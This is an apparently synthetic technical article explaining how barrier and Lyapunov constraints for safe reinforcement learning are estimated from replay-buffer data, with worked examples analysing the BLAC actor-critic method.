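# Control Barrier and Lyapunov Constraints Estimated from Replay-Buffer Data in Reinforcement Learning

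## What do barrier and Lyapunov constraints require, and what does a replay buffer store?

In reinforcement learning, a program learns to control a system, such as a robot arm or a simulated car, by trying actions and receiving a numerical reward after each one. Control theory, an older engineering discipline with the same aim, has two tools that basic reinforcement learning lacks. A barrier function gives each state of the system a number that is positive well inside the safe region and negative outside it. Limiting how fast this number can fall keeps the system safe. A Lyapunov function gives each state a number that is zero at the goal and positive elsewhere. Requiring this number to shrink at each step brings the system to the goal.

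Engineers normally check both rules with a model, a set of equations that predicts the next state from the current state and the action. Many reinforcement learning programs have no such equations, but they do have a replay buffer, a store of past experience, and researchers have tried to use it to impose the two rules. The best-known attempt is BLAC, a method that Zhao, Gatsis and Papachristodoulou (2023) proposed in *Stable and Safe Reinforcement Learning via a Barrier-Lyapunov Actor-Critic Approach*. It builds both constraints at states drawn from the buffer but also relies on an approximate model of the system.

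### Policies, critics and soft actor-critic

The usual setting is the Markov decision process. At each time step the system is in a state x, the learner takes an action u, the system moves to a next state x' and the learner receives a reward r. The transition probability to x' depends only on x and u, and the learner usually does not know it. A policy π, which control engineers call a controller, assigns to each state an action or a probability distribution over actions. The learner looks for the policy with the highest expected discounted return, E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …], where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less.

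A critic is a network Q(x, u) trained to predict this return for a system that starts in state x, takes action u and then follows the policy. The return from now equals the current reward r plus γ times the return from the next state x'. The algorithm therefore computes a Bellman target, r + γQ(x', u'), where u' is the action the policy would take in x', and adjusts the network until Q(x, u) is close to the target. It can compute the target from one observed next state, without a formula for how the system moves.

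BLAC takes its learning machinery from soft actor-critic (SAC), which Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues introduced in *Soft Actor-Critic* (2018). SAC trains a critic and a policy (the "actor") side by side. The word "soft" refers to a bonus for randomness: the objective adds the policy's entropy, weighted by a temperature α, which encourages exploration. SAC also keeps two critics and uses the lower of their two predictions, because a single critic tends to overestimate. In the form that BLAC uses, the target is

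y = r + γ [ min(Q̄₁(x', ũ'), Q̄₂(x', ũ')) − α log π(ũ' | x') ]

where ũ' is a fresh draw from the present policy at x' and the bars mark slowly updated copies of the critics. The policy update then raises min(Q₁(x, ũ), Q₂(x, ũ)) − α log π(ũ | x) for actions ũ that the present policy draws at x. The algorithm can also adjust α by itself, by holding the entropy above a floor, an addition that *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (2018) describes and BLAC adopts.

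Both updates use buffer states, which earlier policies visited, but the policy update takes its actions from the current policy. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that this is why SAC does not need importance sampling, which reweights old data by how likely the new policy would have been to produce it.

### What the buffer holds

Each record in a replay buffer is a transition. SAC stores the state, action, reward and next state. BLAC also stores a cost c, defined as the distance between the next state x' and the desired state, so its record is (x, u, r, c, x'). The stored action is the one in the record, and the current action is the one that the policy being trained would take in the same state. For each update, the algorithm draws a minibatch, which is a small random sample of transitions. Random sampling breaks up the correlation between consecutive records and allows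 each record to be used in many updates.

A replay buffer mixes data from many policies because the policy is updated many times before old data is replaced. In *Revisiting Fundamentals of Experience Replay* (2020), Fedus, Ramachandran and colleagues describe the common design, a circular buffer in which each new transition replaces the oldest. In their example, which uses the standard settings from early Atari research, the buffer holds one million transitions and the policy is updated once every four environment steps, so the oldest transition comes from a policy 250,000 updates out of date. SAC makes at least one update per environment step, so a buffer of the same size would reach back at least a million updates. *Scalable Strategies for Continual Learning with Replay* (2025) reports that four or more updates per step are now common in the best agents. At four updates per step, the buffer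 would span four million updates.

Fedus and colleagues treat age as a loose proxy for how far the data depart from the present policy, because a policy that cycles through a few behaviours could match very old data. They trained Rainbow, an algorithm for Atari games, on 14 games with a buffer capacity of one million transitions. When they let the oldest policy age to 2.5 million updates instead of 250,000, the median result fell 57 percent below the baseline. With a limit of 25,000, it rose 17 percent above. Part of that gap may come from the amount of data, since every run made the same number of updates and the runs with fresher buffers therefore collected more. On two games with very rare rewards, older data helped.

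### The barrier condition

Let h be a function of the state, and call the set of states with h(x) ≥ 0 the safe set. Safety in the control-theoretic sense means that this set is forward invariant: a system that starts in it never leaves. The discrete-time barrier condition is

h(x') ≥ (1 − η) h(x), with η between 0 and 1.

The condition lets h fall by at most a fraction η of its present value in one step. Induction shows that this is enough to keep h non-negative if h(x₀) ≥ 0 and the condition holds at every step. If h(x_t) ≥ 0, then h(x_{t+1}) ≥ (1 − η)h(x_t) ≥ 0, because 1 − η is non-negative. Applying this repeatedly gives h(x_t) ≥ (1 − η)^t h(x₀) ≥ 0 for every t. *Shield Model Predictive Path Integral* (2023) uses the same argument for a system that starts outside the safe set, where h(x₀) is negative. If η > 0, the lower bound then rises towards zero and the state converges to the safe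 set, though it may never enter it.

The parameter η sets how quickly the system may approach the boundary. At η = 1 the condition reduces to h(x') ≥ 0, so the system may reach the boundary in a single step. At η = 0, h may never decrease. *Safe Polytope-in-Polytope Motion Planning and Control with Control Barrier Functions* (2026) notes that smaller values keep the state further from the boundary. However, Zeng, Li and Sreenath (2021) point out in *Enhancing Feasibility and Safety of Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* that smaller values can also leave the controller with no admissible action.

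The function h is a control barrier function (CBF) only if, at every state in the safe set, some available action satisfies the inequality. Using h therefore requires showing both that such an action always exists and that the policy takes it. The first condition can fail even when h looks sensible. For example, distance to a wall is not a CBF for a heavy car with weak brakes, because close to the wall at high speed every action ends in a crash. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, distinguish the constraint set, which contains the states the designer allows, from a safe set, a subset that the system can be made never to leave. For their simulated car on a race track, the largest safe set shrinks inward from the track edge as speed rises. In BLAC, the designer specifies h before training, and Zhao and colleagues list the difficulty of finding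 a valid h among their method's limitations.

The inequality covers only the sampled time steps, so what happens between them needs a separate check. Sign conventions also vary. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2025) defines the safe set by h ≤ 0, which reverses the barrier inequality.

### The Lyapunov condition

Let L be non-negative, zero at the goal and positive elsewhere. The Lyapunov condition is

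L(x') ≤ (1 − β) L(x), with β above 0 and at most 1.

Applying the Lyapunov condition t times gives L(x_t) ≤ (1 − β)^t L(x₀), a geometric decay. With β = 0.1, L drops below a tenth of its starting value within 22 steps. If at every state some action achieves the decrease, L is a control Lyapunov function (CLF). The barrier condition has the same algebra with the inequality reversed, so it gives a shrinking lower bound on h instead of a shrinking upper bound on L. With β = 0, the Lyapunov condition shows only that L never grows, and Kushwaha and Biron note that a proof of convergence then typically needs a further argument.

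The theory behind BLAC uses a weaker version, in which L must decrease on average over the states that the policy visits. Under further assumptions, this gives stability in mean cost, which means that the expected cost, here the expected distance from the goal, tends to zero over time. Zhao and colleagues state that this is a convergence property and differs from Lyapunov stability, which also requires a system that starts near the goal to stay near it. Their L is a network's estimate of discounted future cost.

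### A point and a wall

In a simple example, a point at position x on a line moves according to x' = x + 0.1u. The goal is at x = 0 and there is a wall at x = 1. If h(x) = 1 − x, the distance to the wall, and η = 0.2, then h is a valid CBF because the action u = 0 leaves h unchanged and so always satisfies the condition.

At x = 0.9 the distance is h = 0.1, and after one step it must be at least 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. The next position can therefore be at most 0.92, so u can be at most 0.2. The same calculation for any x gives u ≤ 2(1 − x).

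| Position x | h(x) | Smallest permitted h(x') | Largest permitted u |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A policy that always pushes toward the wall as hard as the barrier condition permits moves the point from 0.9 to 0.92, then to 0.936, and never reaches the wall. To illustrate the Lyapunov condition, take L(x) = |x| and β = 0.1. At x = 0.9, the next position must lie within 0.81 of the goal, which requires a push to the left with u ≤ −0.9. Any such action also meets the barrier condition. The two conditions do not conflict here because the goal lies on the safe side of the wall.

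SAC's policies are random, so a guarantee for every step requires the inequality to hold for every action the policy might draw. If the policy at x = 0.9 draws u from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5, the average action is well within the limit of 0.2, but about a third of the draws exceed it.

### Per-step and cumulative constraints

Most work on safe reinforcement learning states safety in another way. The constrained Markov decision process adds a safety cost to each transition and requires the expected discounted total to stay below a budget d:

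E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] ≤ d.

Suppose the cost is 1 for every step that the point spends beyond the wall and 0 otherwise, with no discounting and a budget of 1 per run. A policy meets the constraint if it spends one step beyond the wall in every run, or if it stays clear in nine runs out of ten and spends ten steps beyond the wall in the tenth. Discounting loosens the constraint further, since with γ = 0.99 a violation at step 100 counts for 0.37 of an immediate one.

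Under a per-step constraint, low cost at one step cannot offset excess cost at another, as *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) explains. The survey *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) defines a version of the decision process in which every transition must respect the cost limit. *FISAR* (2020) shows that one can rewrite a per-step limit as a cumulative one, with a cost of 0 or 1 at each step, a finite horizon and no discounting. If the budget is zero, the expected number of violations must be zero, so violations have probability zero. The weakness of the cumulative form therefore comes more from the positive budgets and discounting that people use with it than from summing costs. The cumulative form suits a task that can tolerate a few violations per run, since nobody can say in advance at which steps to allow them.

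The barrier condition is stricter than a plain per-step limit. From x = 0.9, the action u = 0.5 moves the point to 0.95, which is still on the safe side of the wall. But the action violates the condition because it halves h, and h may fall by at most a fifth in one step.

### The next state under the current action

Both inequalities contain x', the next state under the current policy. A controller that has a model can compute x' from it. Wang and colleagues give the standard construction, a safety filter that replaces a policy's proposed action with the nearest action whose predicted next state satisfies the barrier condition. For the point and the wall, the filter applies the smaller of the proposed action and 2(1 − x). The factor of 2 is η divided by the coefficient 0.1 in the equation of motion, so a learner that does not know the coefficient cannot derive the filter.

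Kushwaha and Biron correctly observe that one can evaluate the discrete-time conditions on a sampled transition without derivatives of h or L along the dynamics. However, the x' in that transition resulted from the stored action, which may differ from the action u that the current policy would take at x. A learner with no model therefore has x and u but not the x' they would produce. BLAC predicts this next state using a nominal model plus a correction learned from data by statistical regression, then evaluates h and L there.

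## Why can a stored transition not constrain the current policy directly?

Suppose the replay buffer for the point and the wall holds a transition from x = 0.9 in which an earlier policy took the action u = 0. The point did not move, so the stored next state is x' = 0.9, where h = 0.10. The barrier condition requires at least 0.08. The constraint residual is the amount by which a sample violates the inequality:

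C = (1 − η)h(x) − h(x').

A residual of zero or less satisfies the condition. Here C = 0.08 − 0.10 = −0.02, so the sample counts as safe.

The policy has changed since then, and at x = 0.9 it now takes u = 0.8. This action moves the point to 0.98, where h = 0.02, and the residual is 0.06. The stored value of −0.02 is correct only for the action that produced it.

The algorithm can also penalise a safe policy. This happens if the old policy pushed with 0.8 and the current one stands still, because the stored residual is +0.06. Lyapunov constraints have the same problem. With L(x) = |x|, β = 0.1 and a starting position of 0.9, the next position must lie within 0.81 of the goal. A stored action of −1 reaches 0.80 and satisfies the condition, but a current policy that stands still stays at 0.9 and violates it by 0.09.

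The error depends on how far apart the two actions are and how strongly an action affects h. One unit of push changes h(x') by 0.1, so the residuals for u = 0 and u = 0.8 differ by 0.08. A learner that knew an upper bound K on this sensitivity could add a safety margin to the stored residual, equal to K times the distance between the actions. With K = 0.1, the result is 0.06, which equals the true residual. With a loose bound of K = 0.5, the rule would reject every action more than 0.04 away from the stored one. In *Learning State-Action Control Barrier Functions for Model-Free Control under Constraints*, He, Shi and colleagues (2025) question whether a learner can obtain a tight bound for an unknown system.

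### The missing gradient

Even a correct residual would not be enough to train the policy. Training adjusts the policy's parameters θ by gradient descent, which requires the derivative of the residual with respect to θ. The stored residual depends only on x and x', which are fixed in the buffer, so this derivative is zero and a penalty built from the residual only adds a constant to the policy's loss. Many constrained algorithms multiply the penalty by a weight that grows while violations persist. Here the weight would keep growing as long as violating transitions appeared in the minibatches, with no effect on the policy.

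With a model x' = f(x, u), the chain rule gives the derivative:

dC/dθ = −(dh/dx') · (∂f/∂u) · (∂u/∂θ).

For the point, dh/dx' = −1 and ∂f/∂u = 0.1, so the residual rises by 0.1 for each unit increase in u. Reducing u from 0.8 to 0.2 removes the violation of 0.06. The learner has access to h and its own policy, but a single stored transition does not contain ∂f/∂u.

Zhang, So and colleagues (2025), in *Discrete GCBF Proximal Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Safe Optimal Control*, face this problem with barrier constraints under unknown dynamics. They use the score-function gradient, which needs no derivative of f:

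dE[C]/dθ = E[ C · ∇θ log π(u | x) ], with u drawn from the current policy.

The algorithm tries random actions and makes those with high residuals less likely. Suppose the policy at x = 0.9 draws u from a normal distribution with mean 0.8 and standard deviation 0.5. The expression in brackets, taken with respect to the mean, then averages exactly 0.1, the derivative the model gives. But a single sample of it has a standard deviation of about 0.19, so the learner needs roughly 340 samples to reduce the standard error to 0.01. The samples must also come from the current policy, and Zhang and colleagues collect them in new runs, not from a replay buffer.

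### Predicting the next state or scoring the action

The most direct fix is to use a model to compute the next state for the current action, as BLAC does. The buffer then supplies only the state x at which the algorithm evaluates the constraint. If the model is known in advance, the method relies on the model being accurate at the states and actions the policy now uses.

A learned model depends on having varied actions in the data. If every stored transition near x = 0.9 has u = 0, then x' = x in all of them and any coefficient on u fits equally well. If the learned coefficient were 0.02 instead of 0.1, the model would predict x' = 0.916 for u = 0.8. The predicted residual would be −0.004, so the real violation of 0.06 would go unnoticed. *V-OCBF* (2025), a method for learning barrier functions from a fixed dataset, fits a dynamics model but does not use it to train the barrier function,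 because the model would let the network extrapolate to actions that the data do not support. It uses the model only after training, when the barrier function filters the controller's actions. He and colleagues add that errors in the model and errors in a learned certificate compound.

SAC's critic avoids the mismatch because it takes the action as an input, so training pairs the observed next state with the stored action. A barrier or Lyapunov function can also take the action as an input, as in the work of He and colleagues on barrier functions and in *Off Policy Lyapunov Stability in Reinforcement Learning* (Gill and Constantiescu, 2025) on Lyapunov functions. Each transition trains the function at the stored action, and the policy update then evaluates it at the current policy's action. This works only if the network generalises correctly from stored actions to current ones, so it needs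 much the same variety of data as a learned model, although it predicts only a single number rather than a whole next state. A critic that takes only the state and learns from stored next states does not avoid the mismatch, because it estimates the cost that followed from older policies' actions.

### Reweighting stored actions

Importance sampling multiplies each stored residual by the weight

w = π(u | x) / μ(u | x),

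which is the probability density of the stored action under the current policy π divided by its density under the policy μ that took it. The weighted average has the correct expected value for the current policy's actions, at the states in the buffer. It also has a gradient, because w depends on θ.

The old policy must have had some chance of taking every action that the current policy might take. The learner also needs the old policy's density μ(u | x), which SAC and BLAC do not store. A buffer of continuous states rarely contains the same state twice, so the method corrects an average over many states, not the residual at one state.

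The main difficulty is variance. Metelli, Faccio and colleagues (2018), in *Policy Optimization via Importance Sampling*, express the variance of the weights as d₂ − 1, where d₂ is a measure of divergence that equals 1 when the two distributions are identical. N weighted samples are then worth about N/d₂ samples from the current policy. For two normal distributions with the same standard deviation σ and means a distance Δ apart, their formula gives

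d₂ = exp(Δ²/σ²).

Suppose the old policy at x = 0.9 had mean 0 and the current one has mean 0.8. If σ = 0.5, d₂ is 12.9 and a minibatch of 256 transitions has an effective sample size of about 20. If σ = 0.2, d₂ is about 8.9 million, so even a buffer of one million transitions has an effective sample size below one.

The variance comes from rare samples with very large weights. With σ = 0.5, the current policy draws an action above 1.5 about 8 percent of the time, while the old policy did so 0.13 percent of the time. A stored action of 1.5 has a weight of 34. About 70 percent of minibatches of 256 contain no action above 1.5, so they miss the worst violations. In the others, one or two transitions can dominate the estimate.

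This problem is worse for continuous actions than for a few discrete ones. If the old policy gave each discrete action a probability of at least 0.1, no importance weight can exceed 10. For continuous actions drawn from normal distributions with equal σ and different means, the weight is a ratio of densities and has no upper limit. The divergence d₂ also multiplies across independent action dimensions. For a robot with six motors, a shift of one standard deviation in each gives d₂ = e⁶, or about 403, so a minibatch of 256 again has an effective sample size below one.

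The variance can be infinite if the current policy is more random than the old one. The formula in the appendix by Metelli and colleagues is finite only if the current policy's variance is less than twice the old policy's, though their main text gives a looser condition, that the standard deviation is less than twice the old one. *RL-PLUS* (2025), which presents a method for training language models, derives the same variance, calls it the chi-squared divergence, and notes that it becomes extremely large when the policies differ.

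Dividing by the sum of the weights keeps the estimate within the range of the observed residuals but introduces some bias. If one transition carries most of the weight, the estimate is close to that transition's residual, regardless of minibatch size. The method fails for a deterministic policy because a stored continuous action almost never equals the action the current policy would choose.

### Using only recent data

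If the current policy collected the data, the stored actions come from the right distribution and every weight is 1. Gill and Constantiescu note that the change in L between two consecutive states is then a good measure of whether L decreases under the policy. The residual still has no gradient of its own, so the learner needs the score-function method or a similar one.

This fix leaves most of the replay buffer unused. Metelli and colleagues write that standard on-policy methods discard each batch after a single gradient step. Zhang and colleagues need twice the usual simulation because they run the stochastic policy to update it and a deterministic version of it to learn the barrier function.

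One compromise is to keep only transitions from policies close to the current one. The variance of the importance weights measures this closeness more directly than age does. *Ratio-Variance Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) compares this variance with six standard measures of divergence and finds a nearly linear relation when the policies are close. The method penalizes the variance to keep the new policy near the old one, and a learner could also use it to decide which data to drop. The estimated variance becomes unreliable for very old data, because a finite sample misses the largest weights. In the example with σ = 0.2, a typical minibatch of 256 would give an estimate of around 2, but the true variance is 8.9 million.

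### Random dynamics and clipped residuals

So far, the state and action have determined the next state exactly. Now suppose that wind also moves the point 0.1 left or right at each step, with equal chance. At x = 0.9, the action u = 0.2 is the largest push that the barrier condition permits without wind. With wind, the next state is 0.82 or 1.02, and the residual is −0.1 or +0.1, respectively. The expected residual is zero, so the condition holds on average.

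A stored transition contains one of these two outcomes, so its residual differs from the expected residual by 0.1. These errors average out over many transitions. One stored next state therefore gives a noisy but unbiased estimate of the expected residual for the stored action. The critic's Bellman target relies on the same property.

Many methods clip each residual C to max(0, C) before averaging, including those of Zhao and colleagues, Gill and Constantiescu, and Zhang and colleagues. Clipping stops a margin in one state from cancelling a violation in another. With the gusts, however, the clipped residuals are 0 and 0.1, and their average is 0.05, so a policy that exactly meets the expected condition appears to violate it. More transitions do not help, because the average converges to 0.05. If the noise is normal with standard deviation s and the expected residual is zero, the upward bias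 is about 0.4s.

Averaging before clipping reduces the bias. With two independent next states for the same state and action, the bias falls from 0.05 to 0.025, and with 100 it is about 0.004. A buffer of continuous states and actions normally has only one next state for each pair, so the learner can instead train a network to predict the expected residual from the state and action, and clip the prediction. *Reinforcement Learning for Safe Robot Control using Control Lyapunov Barrier Functions* (Du, Han and colleagues, 2023) averages over stored transitions without clipping. This avoids the bias but lets margins in some states offset violations in others.

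Whether the 0.05 is an error depends on the guarantee the designer wants. At u = 0.2, half the gusts push the point to 1.02, beyond the wall. If the point must never cross the wall, the clipped average is the better test, because it is zero only when violations have probability zero. Zhang and colleagues reject a constraint on the mean residual for this reason. In their setting, only the policy is random, and they leave random dynamics to future work.

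Stability in mean cost concerns expected values, so requiring the clipped average to be zero is stricter than the theory needs for a Lyapunov constraint. At x = 0.9, a push of 0.9 to the left is enough for L to shrink by a tenth on average, but satisfying the condition under both gusts requires a push of 1.9. If the noise is normally distributed, no action can rule out a violation, so the clipped average never reaches zero.

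The repairs draw on the buffer to different degrees:

| Repair | From the buffer | From elsewhere | Source of the policy gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known model | States x | Equations that predict x' | Derivative of the model |
| Learned model | States x, and (x, u, x') to fit the model | Often a nominal model to start from | Derivative of the fitted model |
| Certificate that takes the action as input | (x, u, x') and usually a cost or safety signal | The current policy's action at x or x' | Derivative of the certificate with respect to the action |
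| Reweighting | (x, u, x') and the old policy's density for u | The current policy's density for u | Derivative of the weights |
| Recent data only | The newest (x, u, x') | A steady supply of new experience | Score function |

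## How does the Barrier-Lyapunov Actor-Critic build both constraints from a minibatch?

At each environment step, BLAC draws a minibatch from the replay buffer, predicts where the current policy's action would lead from each sampled state, and adds any violation of the barrier and Lyapunov conditions to the policy's loss. BLAC uses the stored actions and next states to train its critics and correct its model, so they affect these constraints only indirectly.

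### Predicting the next state

Zhao and colleagues assume that the system has the form

x' = f(x) + g(x)u + d(x).

The term f(x) is the next state if the action is zero, and g(x) is the effect of each unit of action. Together they form the nominal model, which the designer knows before training. This model is control-affine, meaning that the action enters only as a multiple of g(x). The last term, d(x), is whatever the nominal model leaves out.

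BLAC estimates d with a Gaussian process, a regression method that predicts the value at a new state from the values at similar states. The Gaussian process also gives each prediction a variance, which grows with distance from the data. Each stored transition provides one observation of d, calculated as x' − f(x) − g(x)u. Old data cause no mismatch here, because u is the action that produced x' and the physics are the same whichever policy chose u.

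Suppose the nominal model of the point is x' = x + 0.1u, but a steady wind also moves the point 0.01 to the right at each step. A stored transition from x = 0.9 with u = 0 ends at 0.91, and one with u = −1 ends at 0.81. Both give d(0.9) = 0.01.

The correction takes only the state as input, so it cannot represent an error in g. Suppose there is no wind, but the nominal model has a coefficient of 0.08 where the true one is 0.1. The error is 0.02u, and the regression averages it over the stored actions. If those actions average zero near x = 0.9, the learned correction there is zero. The constraint then allows a push of 0.25, which actually moves the point to 0.925, past the limit of 0.92. Both of BLAC's experiments use disturbances that depend only on the state, so they do not test this case.

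The policy update uses only the mean of the Gaussian process, so a correction far from any data counts as much as one supported by many observations. Zhao and colleagues also stop updating the Gaussian process after a certain number of episodes, because it scales poorly to large datasets. If the policy later reaches new states, the model's predictions there still depend on the early data.

### From residuals to averages

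Write x̂' for the predicted next state under the current action. At each state in the minibatch, BLAC requires

h_i(x̂') − h_i(x) ≥ −η h_i(x) for every barrier function h_i,

L(x̂') − L(x) ≤ −β L(x).

These are the barrier and Lyapunov conditions in a slightly different arrangement. A task can have several barrier functions, for example one per obstacle. BLAC then clips the residuals with the function ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which turns each inequality into an equation:

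ReLU(h_i(x) − h_i(x̂') − η h_i(x)) = 0,

ReLU(L(x̂') − L(x) + β L(x)) = 0.

Let C̄_i and S̄ be the averages of the clipped barrier and Lyapunov residuals over the minibatch. The policy, with parameters θ, has to solve

minimise −V(θ) subject to C̄_i = 0 for every i, and S̄ = 0,

where V is SAC's usual objective, the predicted reward plus the entropy bonus.

Suppose a minibatch contains two states, 0.9 and 0.5, at which the current policy samples pushes of 0.8 and −0.8, respectively. Let η = 0.2 and β = 0.1, include the wind correction of 0.01, and assume for now that the Lyapunov network returns L(x) = |x|.

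| State x | Action u | Predicted x̂' | Barrier residual | Clipped | Lyapunov residual | Clipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.99 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | −0.8 | 0.43 | −0.17 | 0 | −0.02 | 0 |
| Average | | | −0.05 | 0.035 | 0.08 | 0.09 |

Without clipping, the margin at 0.5 would hide the barrier violation at 0.9. Omitting the wind correction would understate that violation, giving a barrier residual of 0.06.

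A clipped average of zero means that every sampled state meets the condition for the action drawn there, but a positive average is a poor measure of the worst violation. In a minibatch of 256, a single violation of 2.56 gives the same average as a violation of 0.01 at every state, and BLAC's loss penalizes both cases equally. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead gives each state its own penalty weight, which a network computes from the state.

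### The augmented Lagrangian

To solve the constrained problem, BLAC adds two penalty terms per constraint to the policy's loss:

Loss(θ) = −V(θ) + Σ_i [ λ_i C̄_i + (ρ_i/2) C̄_i² ] + ζ S̄ + (ρ_ζ/2) S̄².

The augmented Lagrangian method combines two penalties on constraint violations. The multipliers λ_i and ζ weight a linear penalty, and the algorithm raises them while violations persist. The coefficients ρ_i and ρ_ζ weight a squared penalty.

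The barrier condition alone, at x = 0.9, shows why the loss has both terms. The largest push it permits there, given the wind, is 0.1. Suppose the critic predicts 0.2 more reward for each extra unit of push. With only a squared penalty and ρ = 20, the push that minimises the loss is 1.1, which moves the point to 1.02, beyond the wall. With ρ = 200, the push is 0.2, still over the limit. Only an infinite ρ would reduce it to 0.1, and *Achieving Constraints in Neural Networks* (2023) warns that a very large ρ makes the problem stiff and slows convergence.

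The multiplier λ removes the need for an infinite penalty coefficient ρ. In the textbook method, the algorithm minimises the loss fully, then adds ρ times the remaining residual to λ. At a push of 1.1 the residual is 0.1, so with ρ at 20, λ rises from 0 to 2. Minimising the loss again with the same ρ gives a push of exactly 0.1.

Most earlier work on constrained reinforcement learning uses the multiplier without the squared term, a method called primal-dual or dual ascent. The multiplier grows only as violations accumulate, so it responds late and can overshoot, causing oscillations. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* argues that the squared term damps these oscillations because it reacts to a violation immediately.

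BLAC changes the textbook method in two ways. It takes one gradient step on the policy instead of fully minimising, which is hard to do in reinforcement learning. It also raises each multiplier by the residual times a small learning rate instead of ρ. After each update, it multiplies every ρ by a constant greater than 1.

Zhao and colleagues give these settings only as symbols. Baldisseri, Lops and colleagues later applied BLAC to insulin dosing in *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning Control of Type 1 Diabetes* (2026). They start the multipliers at 0 with a learning rate of 0.0015, and start each ρ at 1 with a growth factor of 1.08.

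For the first update on the two-state minibatch, we treat the push at 0.9 as the quantity to adjust and ignore the entropy bonus. One more unit of push raises each clipped average by 0.05, the model's coefficient of 0.1 divided by the number of states. The penalties therefore have a slope of 0.05 × (0.035 + 0.09), or about 0.006. The reward term, also averaged over two states, has a larger slope of 0.1 in the opposite direction, so the first update makes the policy push harder toward the wall. The state 0.5 doesn't affect the constraint terms because clipping has set both of its residuals to zero.

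The algorithm then raises λ by about 0.00005 and ζ by about 0.00014, and increases each ρ to 1.08. If the push stayed at 0.8, the penalties would overtake the reward after about 36 updates, when each ρ is near 16. The multipliers would then supply less than half a percent of the total pressure. With these settings, BLAC behaves much like the plain penalty method that the augmented Lagrangian is meant to improve on.

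The growth of ρ also needs a limit. Baldisseri and colleagues train for 100 episodes of 4,320 steps. Increasing ρ once per episode would take it from 1 to about 2,200. Increasing it at every environment step would cause it to overflow double-precision arithmetic during the third episode. BLAC's pseudocode increases ρ at every training step and gives no cap, so a long run needs either a cap or a growth factor very close to 1.

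Clipping also means that BLAC's residuals are never negative, so its multipliers can only rise and its penalties start only when a violation occurs. In the usual form for inequalities, a multiplier falls when the policy satisfies the constraint with room to spare. *CSPO* (2026) explains that the squared penalty in that form starts before a violation, once the residual exceeds −λ/ρ, which is −0.1 for λ = 2 and ρ = 20. BLAC's higher multipliers have no effect at states that meet the conditions, because the clipped residual has no gradient there. But if the buffer holds states where no action can meet both conditions, the multipliers keep growing. A backup controller takes over the system in such situations, but it does not remove those states from the buffer.

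Two later papers from the same research group drop the multiplier's learning rate and return to the textbook update, which increases the multiplier by ρ times the residual. They are *Stable and Safe Human-aligned Reinforcement Learning through Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (Zhao, Miao and colleagues, 2024) and *NLBAC* (Zhao, Miao and colleagues, 2025). *NLBAC*, which presents a successor to BLAC that needs no nominal model, says that this avoids tuning an extra setting.

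*CSPO* warns that tying the multiplier to ρ in this way can make it grow aggressively and cause oscillation in deep reinforcement learning. In the example of the point and the wall, if ρ = 20 and the push is still 0.8, each update adds 1.4 to λ. The multiplier then passes the required value of 2 on the second update, even if the policy has hardly moved. Kushwaha and Biron likewise describe actor-critic methods of this type as sensitive to the tuning of weights and multipliers. The experiments in *NLBAC* support the squared term, however, because the augmented Lagrangian performed better than dual ascent.

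### What comes from the data and what from the model

The policy's gradient passes through the predicted next state x̂'. Since d(x) does not depend on the action, the derivative of x̂' with respect to u is g(x), which comes entirely from the nominal model. The data affect the size of the residual and the state at which BLAC evaluates the slopes of h and L, but they do not correct errors in g(x). If the nominal model of the point had an action coefficient of −0.1 instead of the true 0.1, the barrier penalty at x = 0.9 would push the policy toward the wall, however many transitions the buffer held.

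| Quantity | Source |
|---|---|
| States x where BLAC checks the constraints | Replay buffer |
| Actions u at those states | Current policy |
| f and g | Nominal model |
| Correction d | Gaussian process fitted to stored transitions |
| Barrier functions h_i, and the rates η and β | Designer |
| Cost c | Stored in the buffer, with the desired state set by the designer |
| Lyapunov function L | Network trained on stored states, costs and next states |

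The barrier constraint therefore uses less of the data than the Lyapunov constraint does. In the pseudocode, BLAC stores a transition only when the learned policy is in control, so the buffer excludes transitions from the backup controller.

Zhao and colleagues list the need for a control-affine model as a limitation. They argue that it is acceptable because engineers usually have at least a nominal model of a real system such as a robot arm, and because model-based methods need fewer samples.

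### A Lyapunov network trained on old actions

BLAC trains the Lyapunov network by minimising

E[ (c + γ_c L̄(x') − L(x))² ]

over stored states, costs and next states. Here γ_c is the discount factor for costs and L̄ is a slowly updated copy of the network. The result should approximate the discounted future cost under the current policy, where the cost is the distance from the desired state.

This loss contains no action, unlike SAC's loss for the reward critic. c and x' result from the stored action, and BLAC does not reweight them to match the current policy.

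On a fixed buffer, the loss is lowest when L(x) equals the cost of a policy that chooses actions in the same proportions as the buffer does. That cost may differ from the current policy's. This is an inference from the equation, and Zhao and colleagues do not discuss it.

Sometimes the difference has no effect. Suppose there is no wind, γ_c = 0.9, and the current policy cuts the distance to the goal by a fifth at each step. Its true cost is 2.86|x|. If half of the stored actions at every state also cut the distance by a fifth and the other half left it unchanged, the network would converge to 4.74|x|. The Lyapunov condition compares L at two states, so the constant factor cancels and the condition accepts the same actions with either function.

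The difference matters when the old policies behaved well in some states and badly in others. Suppose they moved from 0.9 to the goal in steps of 0.3 but stood still at 0.8. The network then gives L(0.9) = 0.87 and L(0.8) = 8. The current policy moves from 0.9 to the goal in steps of 0.1. Its true costs are 2.87 at 0.9 and 2.30 at 0.8, a fall of about a fifth, so the move from 0.9 to 0.8 satisfies the condition with β = 0.1. According to the network, the same move raises L from 0.87 to 8, a violation of about 7.2, so BLAC would penalise the policy even though it reaches the goal.

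The bias is less likely to make a bad policy look good. If the policy keeps the system at a state where L is positive, or cycles through such states, L cannot keep falling, so the condition fails whatever data produced L. The exception is a network that returns zero away from the goal, which is possible with the ReLU output that Zhao and colleagues suggest to keep L non-negative. If L is zero at both x and x̂', the condition holds even if the system never reaches the goal.

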